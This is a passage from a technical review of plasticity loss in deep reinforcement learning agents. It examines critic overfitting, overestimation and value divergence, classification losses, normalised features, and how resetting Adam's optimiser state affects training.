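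With its usual batch of 32, this agent draws each transition about eight times on average before it leaves the buffer. In Phoenix, the plasticity injection experiments suggest that plasticity loss began at around 25 million frames, or about 6 million decisions. A buffer of one million transitions would have discarded the earliest experience long before then. Excess replay of early samples is therefore unlikely to explain the loss in this game, unless the first updates left features that later training never replaced.

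The replay ratio still decides whether some agents succeed or fail. In Li and colleagues' test with recorded data, the agents differed only in their number of updates, and those with more updates did worse, so it is fair to call a high ratio a cause of failure in such agents. But extra updates increase several suspected harms at once. They give the critic more chances to memorise its data and to train on its own mistaken estimates.

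Klein and colleagues say that recent work has shifted from early overfitting to measurable properties of the network, such as dead units, growing weights and falling feature rank. But these measurements describe the damaged network, and overfitting to early data could still be one cause of the damage.

### What an overfitted critic should get right

An overfitted model does well on its training data, so if early overfitting ruins these agents, their critics should be accurate on the experience they have trained on most and inaccurate elsewhere. The main rival explanation is that repeated updates towards bootstrapped targets push the critic's values far too high. In that case, its predictions would be wrong even for transitions it has trained on thousands of times.

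The evidence for overfitting is mixed. On the fish task, training error fell as the replay ratio rose, as overfitting predicts, except at the highest ratio. But after millions of updates, Kang and colleagues' SAC agent without resets had a much higher loss on its own buffer than the agents with resets, so it had failed to fit its data, which is almost the opposite of overfitting.

*Topological Experience Replay* (2022) compared agents with replay ratios of 0.25, 1 and 2. At the higher ratios, average predicted values were well above the task's maximum possible return. Nikishin and colleagues show a DrQ run whose values diverged and had not returned to normal after hundreds of thousands of steps.

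The TD error alone cannot show whether the critic is accurate, because it compares the critic's predictions with targets computed from the critic's own predictions. Suppose that every reward is zero and the critic predicts 100 for every state and action. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is 99, so the TD error is only 1, although the true value is 0 and the prediction is off by 100. Testing the critic's accuracy requires comparing its predictions with the returns the agent obtains.

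The priming experiment, which Hussing and colleagues later reran, suits such a test because the agent has so little data to memorise. If overfitting is the cause, the primed critic should predict roughly the right values for its first 100 transitions, even if its predictions for the rest are poor.

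## Overestimated and diverging values

In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) reran the priming experiment and found that the critic's predictions were far too high even for the transitions it had trained on, which overfitting would not explain.

A critic's values can be high for several reasons. Suppose an agent earns between 0 and 1 per step and discounts with $\gamma = 0.99$. No state can then be worth more than 100, the sum of $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots$ A critic that predicts 60 when the agent goes on to collect 40 is overestimating. A critic that predicts 95 for an agent that earns nearly the full reward at every step is right, but large outputs alone can damage a network. A critic that predicts 5,000, far above the maximum possible return, has diverged.

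Overestimation and divergence can look alike for a while, but they have different mechanisms. Overestimation bias comes from taking the highest of several noisy value estimates, and it levels off. In divergence, higher value estimates raise their own training targets, so the estimates keep growing.

### How the maximum biases the estimates

The bootstrapped target in Q-learning contains the highest predicted value among the next actions. Suppose there are four actions, each with a true value of 0, and the critic's error on each is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The errors average out to zero, but their maximum does not. It equals $+1$ unless all four errors are $-1$, which happens one time in 16. The expected maximum is therefore

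$$\tfrac{15}{16}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{16}\cdot(-1) = 0.875,$$

although the best action is really worth 0.

The target then passes this error to the state before. If the estimates already carry a bias of $b_n$ and new errors of the same size appear at every backup, the next bias is

$$b_{n+1} = \gamma\,(b_n + 0.875).$$

In a task where all true values are 0 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bias grows from zero to 0.87 after one backup, 8.3 after ten and 55 after a hundred. It levels off at $0.99 \times 0.875 / 0.01$, or about 87.

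Real agents rarely overestimate this much. When an agent tries an overestimated action, it observes the actual reward, and the critic can correct part of the error. The errors for different actions are also correlated because the same network produces them, which makes their maximum smaller than if they were independent.

Overestimation affects the agent's choices when it differs between states. If every value were too high by 87, the agent would still choose the right actions. In the example, a state with one action has no bias, while a state with 16 actions has a bias of almost 1, so the agent would favour states where it has many actions or noisy estimates.

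Double Q-learning chooses an action with one set of value estimates and takes that action's value from another set. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* traces the method to work by van Hasselt in 2010. If the two sets have independent errors, the second set's estimate for the chosen action is as likely to be too low as too high, and the expected bias is 0. Double DQN chooses the action with the current network and estimates its value with the target network. Because the target network is an older copy of the current one, their errors are not independent and some bias remains.

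Clipped double Q-learning, which SAC uses, trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. In the example, the lower of two independent errors is $+1$ only when both errors are $+1$, which happens one time in four, so the expected error for any given action is $-0.5$. If this error were repeated at every backup, it would compound to about $-50$. But if the policy picks the action with the highest of these lower estimates, the bias is still positive, at about 0.37. Clipping can therefore make an agent's value estimates too high or too low, depending on how strongly its policy favours actions with high estimates.

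### Large targets harm a network even when nothing changes

In their 2024 paper, Lyle and colleagues returned to the simplest of their environments built from image datasets, where the agent earns 1 for each correct action and the next image is random. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that always answers correctly can expect about 99 from future images, so the correct action is worth 100 and each of the nine wrong ones 99. The critic has to learn a difference of 1 on top of an offset of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$.

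This offset builds up during training, because each copy to the target network lets the targets include roughly one more future reward. The DQN agents in this experiment acted at random, so the kind of images they saw never changed. Their targets changed mainly by a growing constant, yet earlier agents in such environments had become harder to train. Lyle and colleagues suspected that the size of the constant caused this, rather than its change.

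They tested this by training a convolutional network on a regression problem that stayed the same throughout training. The network learned the 2023 probe's random sine targets for 10,000 images, with a fixed offset of 0, 8, 16 or 32 added to them. It then trained on new random targets, with either the same offset or none.

A larger offset in the first task's targets led to a higher final loss on the second task, whether the new targets kept that offset or had none. The result with the same offset is more informative, because the network did not have to unlearn the old average and only the small pattern around it was new. Layer normalisation reduced the harm but did not remove it, especially when the new targets had no offset.

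Lyle and colleagues found that the networks stored the offset in the features of the last hidden layer. The features of all images had a large component in one shared direction, which the output layer turned into nearly the same large number for every image. Without layer normalisation, the largest singular value of the features rose from around $10^3$ for targets with an average of 0 to around $10^8$ for targets with an average of 100. The networks could have represented any offset by raising only the output layer's bias, a constant that the layer adds to every prediction, but the bias stayed small.

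A likely reason is that hundreds of other weights moving together can produce an output of 32 much sooner than the bias alone. Adam usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, which was 0.001 here, so the bias would need some 32,000 steps to reach 32.

Two inputs are enough to show why this slows later learning. Suppose that their features are $(100, 1)$ and $(100, -1)$. The first number carries the offset and the second tells the inputs apart. If only the output layer trains, the neural tangent kernel is

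$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 10{,}001 & 9{,}999 \\ 9{,}999 & 10{,}001 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of 20,000 and 2. The larger eigenvalue limits the step size to $2/20{,}000 = 0.0001$. Even at that limit, the error in the difference between the two predictions shrinks by only 0.02% per step, and two thirds of it remains after 2,000 steps. Without the shared component, the network could use a much larger step size and learn the difference almost at once.

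Adam's steps follow a different rule, so these numbers are only an illustration. But Lyle and colleagues measured a kernel with much the same structure after only a few hundred steps on targets with a large average.

In a further test of whether large targets do harm in general, stretching the range of the targets while keeping their average fixed had no effect on how well the network later learned targets of ordinary size. On this evidence, a critic whose values range from $-50$ to 50 may keep its plasticity while one whose values are all 99 or 100 loses it. Overestimation can therefore harm a critic without changing the agent's choices, because a uniform bias adds the same constant to every target and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged.

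To measure plasticity in the RL environment, Lyle and colleagues trained copies of the DQN agent's network for 2,000 steps to fit small changes to its own outputs. With a high discount factor, the agent lost plasticity even with layer normalisation. A higher $\gamma$ also makes an agent rely more on its own predictions (bootstrapping), so this result alone cannot separate the effect of the offset from that of bootstrapping. The regression experiment can, because it involves no bootstrapping.

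### Classification losses

If a critic loses plasticity because it has to output large numbers, one that never has to do so should keep its plasticity. Researchers can test this by training the critic with a classification loss. The critic then outputs a probability for each point on a grid covering the range of possible values, and its prediction is the average of the points, weighted by these probabilities.

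Each target must also become a set of probabilities. The two-hot method divides the target between the two nearest points. On a grid of whole numbers, a target of 20.8 becomes a probability of 0.2 on 20 and 0.8 on 21, which average to 20.8. If $p_i$ are the target probabilities and $\hat p_i$ the critic's, the critic minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\sum_i p_i \log \hat p_i .$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the critic's raw score for point $i$ is $\hat p_i - p_i$, which always lies between $-1$ and 1. With squared error, the gradient grows with the error without limit. *XQC* (2025) gives the bounded gradient as a reason why cross-entropy makes critics easier to optimise. The critic can also predict 100 without large features, by putting a high probability on the point at 100.

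In Lyle and colleagues' environment, the two-hot method appeared to remove the plasticity loss completely at $\gamma = 0.99$, but it caused a new problem at $\gamma = 0$, where there is no offset. The critic's predictions had become almost certain, so its loss jumped when it faced a new task, as in the erasing phase after a change of labels. Mixing a little of a uniform distribution into the targets solved this. In runs ten times longer, agents with none of layer normalisation, a weight penalty or a classification loss soon did no better than guessing on the probe, while agents that combined them did much better.

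*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) tested classification losses in much larger agents. The paper's preferred method, HL-Gauss, replaces the target with a narrow bell curve and gives each grid point the share of the curve nearest to it. With the paper's usual settings and a grid of whole numbers, a target of 20.8 puts about 48% on 21, 30% on 20 and 16% on 22, with the rest further out. Compared with squared error, HL-Gauss improved results by about 30% on single Atari games with large networks and by 67% on robotic manipulation, and it roughly doubled scores when one agent learned many Atari games.

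Farebrother and colleagues attribute the gains from a classification loss mainly to better handling of noisy and changing targets. Bordne and Biedenkapp note that the advantage on Atari depended on random noise in the agent's actions, which supports the explanation about noisy targets. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) also found a classification loss crucial, this time in an agent that learns from fresh data.

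These results are weaker evidence about target size than those from the small environment, because a classification loss changes several things at once. For example, the critic's prediction becomes an average of grid points between 0 and 100, so it can never exceed 100. This cap rules out extreme divergence whether or not large targets were damaging the features.

### How values diverge

Values diverge when an update that raises a prediction raises its target even more. Suppose a critic has a single weight $w$, and predicts $w$ for one state and action and $2w$ for the state and action that follow. All rewards are zero, so both true values are 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target for the first prediction is $1.98w$. A step of size 0.1 towards this target multiplies $w$ by 1.098, which widens the gap between the prediction and its target. After 100 updates, $w$ has grown from 1 to about 11,500.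 A target network would slow this growth but not stop it.

If the agent also trained on the second state and action, and the episode ended there, the target for that pair would be 0. These updates would pull $w$ down about four times as hard as updates on the first pair push it up. The values can grow only because the agent never trains on the prediction that its target uses.

This can easily happen in SAC. The buffer holds actions from older policies, but the target uses an action from the current policy, which favours actions the critic rates highly. The critic may never have trained on that action.

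Hussing and colleagues studied value overestimation in the priming experiment. They collected 1,000 transitions with random actions on a simple task in which a simulated finger spins an object, then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 SAC updates on them before normal training began. The estimated values of the stored states and actions started at a reasonable level but rose drastically. More updates led to larger values and lower returns. The data did not change during priming, so new experience cannot have caused the rise.

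These agents could still learn, unlike those in the original experiment, which used a different task and only 100 transitions. Many started later because the critic first had to unlearn its inflated values. In some runs, the values fell abruptly from very high to very low, and the effective rank of the critic's features fell with them. An agent whose rank had fallen too far sometimes stayed stuck, which may explain the permanent failures in the original experiment.

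To test the role of unseen actions, Hussing and colleagues added a penalty during priming that kept the policy close to the actions in the buffer. The values diverged much less but still rose too high, so unseen actions explain much, but not all, of the effect.

They initially suspected that Adam's momentum terms made the growth worse. In a further experiment with a smoother activation function, the divergence almost disappeared when they replaced Adam with gradient descent and ordinary momentum. It became larger with RMSProp, which has no momentum but scales steps by the gradient's recent squared size. The scaling therefore seems to be the problem.

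SAC's value estimates diverged even though it uses clipped double Q-learning. Hussing and colleagues conclude that this divergence comes mainly from a failure of optimisation, not from the statistical bias that clipping was designed to reduce.

The same failure occurred without priming. Hussing and colleagues trained five SAC agents, with 32 updates per step, on a task where a simulated humanoid learns to run. The values diverged at arbitrary times, not just early in training, and the critic's loss on its own data rose with them, which is again evidence against overfitting. Because of the timing, they suspect that divergence depends on how well the data covers the possible states and actions, not on how much experience the agent has collected.

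### Normalised features and what resets still add

A penalty on large weights and dropout each reduced the divergence during priming, but neither was enough. Hussing and colleagues then changed the critic itself. If $\phi$ is the output of its last hidden layer and $w$ the weights of the output layer, the new critic predicts

$$Q = w^\top \frac{\phi}{\lVert \phi \rVert}.$$

The normalised features always have length 1, so no prediction can exceed the length of $w$. The earlier layers can no longer inflate the values by producing larger features, so the output layer has to learn the scale of the values.

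When its features were scaled to unit length, an agent learned immediately after 100,000 priming updates, and its values had the right scale. An ordinary weight penalty shrinks weights everywhere, even when high values fit the data. With unit-length features, the output layer can still represent those high values.

On 15 simulated-robot tasks, with ten random seeds and 500,000 environment steps, the new critic did much better than ordinary SAC without resets at both 8 and 32 updates per step. With 8 updates, its average score was about the same as that of SAC with resets and 32 updates. Much of the benefit of resets at high replay ratios may therefore come from clearing out diverged values.

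Resets still helped. The new agent's scores fell slightly between 8 and 32 updates per step, and resetting only the policy network recovered much of the drop. Resetting the critic as well improved scores further, giving the highest average of all. The remaining failures are at least partly in the policy, which normalising the critic's features cannot repair.

Results on a task in which a one-legged robot learns to hop suggest that resets may also help when value estimates are too low. SAC with resets beat the new critic design on this task, but lost to it when Hussing and colleagues used one critic instead of two. Using two had therefore probably made the value estimates too low. One critic helped in only a few tasks, though, and made learning unstable in others. Clipping, which takes the lower of the two critics' estimates, thus seems to solve a different problem from normalised features,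 and an agent may need both.

Resets can fail where normalisation works. On tasks with a simulated dog, SAC with resets did no better than a random policy, while the critic with normalisation learned well with only one update per step. Hussing and colleagues argue that a reset helps only if the agent's first policy has earned some reward, because the reset network has to relearn from that policy's data.

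In these comparisons, normalisation may have helped in ways other than preventing divergence. Features of fixed length also limit the large shared component that Lyle and colleagues found in networks trained on offset targets. *Scaling CrossQ with Weight Normalization* (2025) reports that value errors tend to explode at high replay ratios unless prevented, and that fixing the size of the weights allowed an agent with batch normalisation to benefit from more updates. Fixing the size of the weights also affects the effective learning rate, so this benefit may not come only from controlling value errors.

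### Divergence without collapse, and collapse without divergence

Diverged critics often have dormant units and low effective rank too, which makes it hard to tell what stopped an agent from learning. Two 2026 studies tracked these problems separately.

Bordne and Biedenkapp trained SAC on robot tasks with random noise in the observations, and recorded the critic's score on their plasticity probe and the highest value it predicted in each batch. On a running quadruped, the predicted values diverged under strong noise, and training did not recover. Most failed runs on this task also lost plasticity catastrophically. On a walking humanoid, the predicted values showed no comparable growth, and agents often failed with only mild plasticity loss.

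Layer normalisation mainly prevented divergence but still allowed some plasticity loss, while resets prevented both. Combining the two worked less well than resets alone at every level of observation noise. Bordne and Biedenkapp conclude that in noisy tasks, keeping values stable matters more than avoiding overfitting to early samples. However, the evidence for divergence comes mostly from the quadruped, with five seeds per setting.

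In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which agents would diverge. They did 612 training runs of SAC and TD3 on five simulated-robot tasks, with 2 to 16 updates per step. To make divergence common, they used networks with two hidden layers of 2,048 units and no normalisation. A monitor stopped a run if the critic's loss exceeded $10^8$ or its average value exceeded $10^6$ in magnitude. The loss almost always reached its limit first, when the values were around $10^5$.

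On HalfCheetah, a running task, more than three quarters of the critic's units were dormant at 16 updates per step, and its effective rank had fallen sharply. The agents still kept improving for 60,000 steps, their values stayed in the hundreds, and the monitor stopped none of them. The collapse may have hurt performance, because periodic critic resets gave higher final returns in all six pairs of runs with matching seeds.

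The prediction test used Walker2d and Ant at four updates per step, where only some runs with identical settings diverged. The monitor stopped 31 of 64 Walker2d runs and 11 of 32 Ant runs within 80,000 steps. For each run, Bu and colleagues measured how fast the logarithm of the critic's average value grew between steps 5,000 and 15,000. When they compared pairs of runs, the one with faster early growth stopped first in 78% of pairs on Walker2d and 98% on Ant, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

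The share of dormant units at step 15,000 did not predict which runs would diverge. When a run that later diverged was paired with one that did not, the diverging run had more dormant units in 53% of pairs on Walker2d and 43% on Ant, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Early growth in the values did give a warning well in advance. At step 15,000, the values of diverging Walker2d runs still had to grow by a median factor of 122 before the monitor stopped them.

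The drop in effective rank after learning began predicted whether a run would diverge about as well as the growth in values did. Of 24 runs measured more frequently, only 14 showed a clear change in rank before they stopped, typically 500 steps after the values changed. This timing suggests that the values grew first, but the two changes were so closely linked that the experiment can't establish which caused the other.

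The title's claim that growing values are not recoverable goes further than the evidence, because the monitor stopped every diverging run before anyone could see whether its values would recover. Four Ant runs that the monitor did not stop continued to 200,000 steps. Their values peaked between 8,000 and 70,000 and then fell to a few hundred, so growth on this scale is sometimes reversible, although three of the four were rising again at the end.

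The experiment also gives little information about how well the agents learned. No Ant run at four updates per step recorded a positive return, and early value growth on Walker2d was almost unrelated to a run's best return. None of Bu and colleagues' 32 Walker2d runs with layer normalisation diverged, while 17 of 32 matching runs without it did. But where neither version diverged, the median return was 85 with normalised critics and 252 with ordinary ones.

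The findings may also depend on network size. Bu and colleagues trained 24 Walker2d agents with the standard 256 units per layer and a batch of 256, and none diverged in 40,000 steps at 16 updates per step. All ten wide agents diverged in the same setting. The two groups differed in the size of both networks and in batch size, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

Standard critics can also diverge, because the ones that did so in Hussing and colleagues' experiments also had 256 units per layer. For TD3, the monitor stopped Walker2d runs only at 16 updates per step, and early growth predicted which runs would be stopped no better than chance.

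### Can lost plasticity cause overestimation?

Overestimated and diverging values can damage a network, but a loss of plasticity might also make value errors worse. A critic that learns slowly takes longer to correct its mistakes, so they spread further than they would in a more plastic critic. If it predicts 40 for a screen worth 20, the bootstrapped targets pass the excess to the screen before, and then to the one before that, for as long as the error lasts.

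Delfosse, Schramowski and colleagues (2021) found some support for this idea. They trained DQN on 15 Atari games with activation functions whose shape the network could learn, each a ratio of two polynomials. They measured overestimation as $(Q - R)/R$, where $Q$ is the predicted value and $R$ the return the agent obtained. These agents overestimated no more than Double DQN with a fixed activation function, even though they lacked Double DQN's correction for the bias from taking a maximum. They also had higher average scores in all 15 games.

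The clearest differences were in games such as Seaquest and Time Pilot, where the agent reaches new stages as it improves. Ordinary DQN's scores fell during training in these games. Double DQN only delayed the fall, which suggests that overestimation was not the only cause. Delfosse and colleagues argue that the agents had failed to adapt to the new stages. To test this, they trained a new agent using activation functions that an earlier agent had learned, with their shapes frozen. The frozen functions helped, but in games with new stages the agents did better when the functions could keep changing.

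This is only weak evidence that losing plasticity causes overestimation. Delfosse and colleagues use "plasticity" to mean adjustable activation functions, and they did not compare a trained network's ability to learn with a fresh network's. Learnable activation functions also change which functions a network can represent from the start.

Their measure of overestimation is also a problem because it divides by the return. If two critics both predict 10 too much, the measured overestimation is 2 for an agent that earns 5 but 0.5 for one that earns 20. The agents with learnable functions earned more, so some of their lower overestimation could reflect better play. Plasticity injection would allow a better test, since it adds new weights without immediately changing any prediction. If lost plasticity causes overestimation, the gap between predicted and actual returns should then shrink faster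 than in an agent without the new weights.

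## Optimiser state and step size

In Hussing and colleagues' priming experiment, value divergence almost disappeared when gradient descent with ordinary momentum replaced Adam. Adam keeps running statistics of past gradients, and most RL agents carry these over from one set of bootstrapped targets to the next. Out-of-date statistics can make the next steps several times too large, which may disable units. Steps can also become too small in effect, because a step of the same nominal size changes a normalised network less as its weights grow.

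### Adam's update

The algorithm of Kingma and Ba treats every weight separately. If $g_t$ is the gradient for one weight at update $t$, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 .$$

The usual decay rates are $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, so $m$ mostly reflects the last ten or so gradients and $v$ the last thousand. Both averages start at zero and are too small at first. Bias correction makes up for this by dividing each by the total weight it has received so far, and the weight $\theta$ then moves by

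$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}, \qquad \hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \quad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady, the fraction is almost exactly 1 or $-1$, so each update moves the weight by about one learning rate, whatever the gradient's size. If the gradient is pure noise, its positive and negative values largely cancel in $m$ but not in $v$, so a typical step is only about 0.23 learning rates.

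The counter $t$ starts at the beginning of training. After 5,000 updates both correction factors are above 0.99, so bias correction has almost no effect, even if the loss then changes completely.

### When the gradient suddenly jumps

Suppose that a critic has fitted its targets and the gradient for some weight has settled at a tiny value. The target network then copies the critic, the targets move, and the gradient becomes $k$ times larger. Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024), in *Adam on Local Time*, calculate what Adam does next. Ignoring $\epsilon$, the size of the $s$-th step after the jump, in units of the learning rate, is

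$$u_s = \frac{\beta_1^s + k\,(1-\beta_1^s)}{\sqrt{\beta_2^s + k^2(1-\beta_2^s)}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1-\beta_1^s}{\sqrt{1-\beta_2^s}} \quad \text{for very large } k.$$

With the usual decay rates, the first step is $0.1/\sqrt{0.001}$, or about 3.2 learning rates. The steps then grow, because $m$ adapts to the new gradients much faster than $v$ does. They peak at about 6.6 learning rates on the twelfth step, when $m$ has covered 72% of the distance to its new level and $v$ only 1.2%. After 100 steps they are still 3.2 times too large, and after 1,000 steps about 1.3 times. If the gradients grow only tenfold, the steps still peak at about 5.2 learning rates.

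Steps of this size can kill units. In an image of a handwritten digit, the pixel values, each between 0 and 1, add up to roughly 100. If all the incoming weights of a first-layer unit fall by 0.001, a common learning rate, the unit's weighted sum falls by about 0.1. Twelve normal steps in the same direction would lower it by 1.2, while the first twelve steps after a large jump would lower it by 6.8. A unit whose sums ranged from $-1$ to 2 would still respond to some images after the normal steps but would be dead after the larger ones. A run of steps in one direction is quite likely just after an abrupt change of targets, as in the erasing phase.

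Lyle and colleagues showed the collapse in a 2023 paper by training a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units to memorise random labels for 5,000 MNIST images. After a fixed number of updates, they drew new labels and continued training from the same weights. With Adam's usual decay rates, a learning rate of 0.001 and a negligible $\epsilon$ of $10^{-9}$, training soon diverged. Most units saturated, and the network failed at a task that a newly initialised network could solve perfectly.

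Lyle and colleagues prevented this by lowering $\beta_2$ to 0.9, the same value as $\beta_1$, and adding a constant of $10^{-3}$ to $\hat v_t$ under the square root. When the decay rates are equal, $m$ and $v$ average over the same gradients with the same weights. An average can never exceed the square root of the average square, so no step can be larger than the learning rate. The constant matters when gradients are small. If a gradient jumps from $10^{-5}$ to 0.01, the constant keeps the denominator above 0.03, so the steps stay below a third of the learning rate. The researchers changed both settings together, so the experiment doesn't show whether either would have been enough alone.

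Many RL agents already have some of this protection. The original DQN used a much larger $\epsilon$ than the default in optimisation libraries, and Lyle and colleagues suspect that RL researchers settled on such values because large values keep training stable when targets change. Ellis and colleagues add that PPO implementations commonly use $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-8}$ and also clip the gradient norm. The MNIST collapse is therefore more extreme than what a well-tuned agent is likely to meet.

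### Old momentum

Another possible fault is that $m$ points in the wrong direction. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2021), in *Correcting Momentum in Temporal Difference Learning*, argue that momentum goes stale in two ways when a critic learns from its own predictions. Let $V$ be the critic's value for a state, and take a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$. Its gradient is $g = (V(s) - r - \gamma V(s'))\,\nabla V(s)$. If later updates move the weights by $\Delta$, the gradient that the same transition would now produce differs from the stored one by about

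$$\big[(\nabla V(s) - \gamma \nabla V(s'))\cdot\Delta\big]\,\nabla V(s).$$

The part with $\nabla V(s)$ also arises in supervised learning, because the prediction has moved, but only bootstrapping adds the part with $\nabla V(s')$, because the target has moved too.

To find out how much this matters, Bengio and colleagues built an ideal form of momentum that recomputes all the recent gradients at the current weights before every update. It takes far too much computation for ordinary use but is useful for comparison. In supervised learning, it was slightly better than ordinary momentum on a simple regression problem and worse on photographs of house numbers.

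The result was different when a network learned the values of a fixed policy in Mountain Car, a small control problem. The ideal momentum gave a significantly lower error, and so did a less computationally demanding correction based on the formula above. Bengio and colleagues also tried features that each respond to a small region of the state space, so that an update in one place barely affects the values elsewhere. With these features, the values hardly drifted and all forms of momentum did equally well. When the regions were wider and overlapped, both the drift and the benefit of the correction increased, which is good evidence for the mechanism.

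The correction helped a network estimate the values of a trained Ms. Pac-Man player, but adding it to PPO and to Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, improved the agents marginally at best. This was despite the drift falling by a factor of two to three. Bengio and colleagues suspect that exploration or overestimation limited these agents instead.

### Resetting the whole optimiser

Some agents update the target network by copying the critic at intervals. The targets stay fixed between copies, so the optimiser's statistics go out of date all at once when a copy is made. Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023), in *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, therefore treat each period between copies as a new optimisation problem and set $m$, $v$ and $t$ to zero at its start.

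After such a reset, the first gradient $g$ gives $m = 0.1g$ and $v = 0.001g^2$. Bias correction turns these into $g$ and $g^2$, so the weight moves by exactly one learning rate, whatever the size of the jump. This step depends on a single batch, including its noise, so for a weight whose gradient is mostly noise, it is about four times as large as a typical step before the reset.

Asadi and colleagues tested the idea with Rainbow on 12 Atari games, using ten random seeds. They varied the number of updates between copies, $K$, from 1 to the default of 8,000. Resetting improved the median score at every value except $K=1$. At that value, Adam is reset before it can accumulate statistics, so every weight moves by one learning rate in a direction set by its latest gradient. Intermediate values of $K$ worked best with resets, while $K$ made almost no difference without them. Resets at random moments,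 equally frequent on average, helped less than resets at the copies, so the timing matters. On 55 games, Rainbow with resets and $K = 1{,}000$ beat standard Rainbow in both mean and median score.

Their explanation is that old gradients contaminate $m$ and $v$ and misdirect the first updates on the new targets. As evidence, they measured the cosine similarity between $m$ and the current gradient, which is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. It averaged 0.389 just before a copy and $-0.002$ just after.

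The drop between these two figures may come partly from how they were measured. The first is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average that already includes the latest gradient with a weight of 0.1 would have a similarity of about 0.44 to it even if successive gradients were unrelated noise. The near-zero figure seems possible only if $m$ did not yet include the new gradient.

In a further test, resetting $v$ alone was effective but resetting $m$ alone was not, and resetting both worked best. This fits the decay rates, since only 0.5% of the old $m$ remains after 50 updates, while 37% of the old $v$ remains after 1,000. Resets also helped Rainbow with RMSProp, which has no $m$. If stale statistics harm these agents, they seem to do so mainly through wrongly scaled steps, and much less through steps in an old direction.

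### Resetting only the counter

Ellis and colleagues propose a smaller change, resetting $t$ to zero but keeping $m$ and $v$. Bias correction then divides the old averages by 0.1 and 0.001, as if they had just started from zero, which multiplies the first step by $\sqrt{0.001}/0.1$, or about 0.32. After a very large jump in the gradient, this exactly cancels the 3.2-fold overshoot. If the gradient has not changed, it makes the steps smaller than normal for a while. The table gives step sizes as multiples of the learning rate for a weight whose gradient is steady before and after the change.

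| Update after the change | Adam, very large jump | Counter reset, very large jump | Counter reset, no jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.80 |

A full reset would give 1 everywhere in this idealised case. The two resets differ when gradients are noisy, because resetting only the counter keeps the averages that filter the noise.

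The researchers trained DQN for 40 million frames on Atari-10, a set of ten games chosen to predict the median score on the whole benchmark, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Resetting the counter gave 65.7% of human performance, compared with 28.8% for plain Adam and 23.5% for a full reset. With PPO, they collected a new batch of data and reset the counter before each round of updates. This beat plain Adam in 33 of 55 Atari games. At the 75th percentile of scores, it reached 338% of human performance, compared with 220% for plain Adam. It also beat plain Adam over a billion steps of Craftax-Classic, a survival game. A full reset did much worse than plain Adam there, probably because PPO makes too few updates on each batch to rebuild the averages. Equal decay rates, which prevented the MNIST collapse when combined with a larger constant, did not improve PPO.

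These results conflict with those of Asadi and colleagues, who found that a full reset helps. When Ellis and colleagues repeated the comparison on the games from that paper, their full reset scored about the same as in the original but still worse than their Adam without resets. The disagreement therefore seems to come partly from how well each group had tuned the agent without resets.

Resetting the counter weakens old momentum even when the averages are kept, because it shrinks the steps just when $m$ is most out of date. By the formula, if the gradient's size stays the same, the old $m$ moves the weights only about a fifth as far as it would without the reset. Ellis and colleagues conclude that contamination cannot explain the gains, since their agents kept the old averages and still improved. Their result shows that old averages are worth keeping, but not that they are harmless.

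Their explanation, a large jump in the gradient, also fits the measurements badly. When a new batch arrived, the gradient norm in PPO agents on Craftax-Classic rose by only about 29% with Adam and 45% with the counter reset, then dropped below its earlier average. If every weight's gradient rose by 29%, Adam's steps would be at most about 27% too large. The gradients of individual weights could jump much more, but the average agent's increase in step size is far below the factor of 6.6 in the idealised case.

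Apart from the effect of $\epsilon$, resetting Adam's step counter is mathematically the same as leaving Adam unchanged and restarting a learning-rate schedule whenever the targets change. This schedule mostly decreases over the 16 or so updates that PPO typically makes per batch, but mostly increases over the thousand or so updates between target-network copies in DQN. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge this schedule as a second benefit, and *Adam Simplified* (2025) likewise describes bias correction as an implicit learning-rate schedule. The schedule probably accounts for most of the gain in PPO.

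It is also unclear how much these effects contribute to lost plasticity. Lyle and colleagues found in 2023 that resetting only the optimiser's state did not improve plasticity in their small RL environments, whereas layer normalisation and resetting the last layer did. New optimiser statistics without new weights also made little difference in the plasticity injection experiments. A reset can prevent an oversized step, but it cannot revive a unit that an earlier step has killed. Agents whose target network changes slowly also have no obvious point at which to reset the optimiser. Asadi and colleagues reset SAC's optimisers every 5,000 steps and saw only a small benefit.

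### How growing weights shrink the steps

Stale averages can also make steps too small. If a weight's gradient falls to a hundredth of its old size, $v$ takes about 9,000 updates to fall to its new level, and until then Adam moves the weight less than it should. This problem corrects itself, but in networks with normalisation layers, steps can keep shrinking throughout training.

Layer normalisation cancels any change in the overall scale of the weights that feed into it. If $f$ is the network's output as a function of those weights, then $f(c\theta) = f(\theta)$ for any positive $c$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives

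$$\nabla f(c\theta) = \tfrac{1}{c}\,\nabla f(\theta).$$

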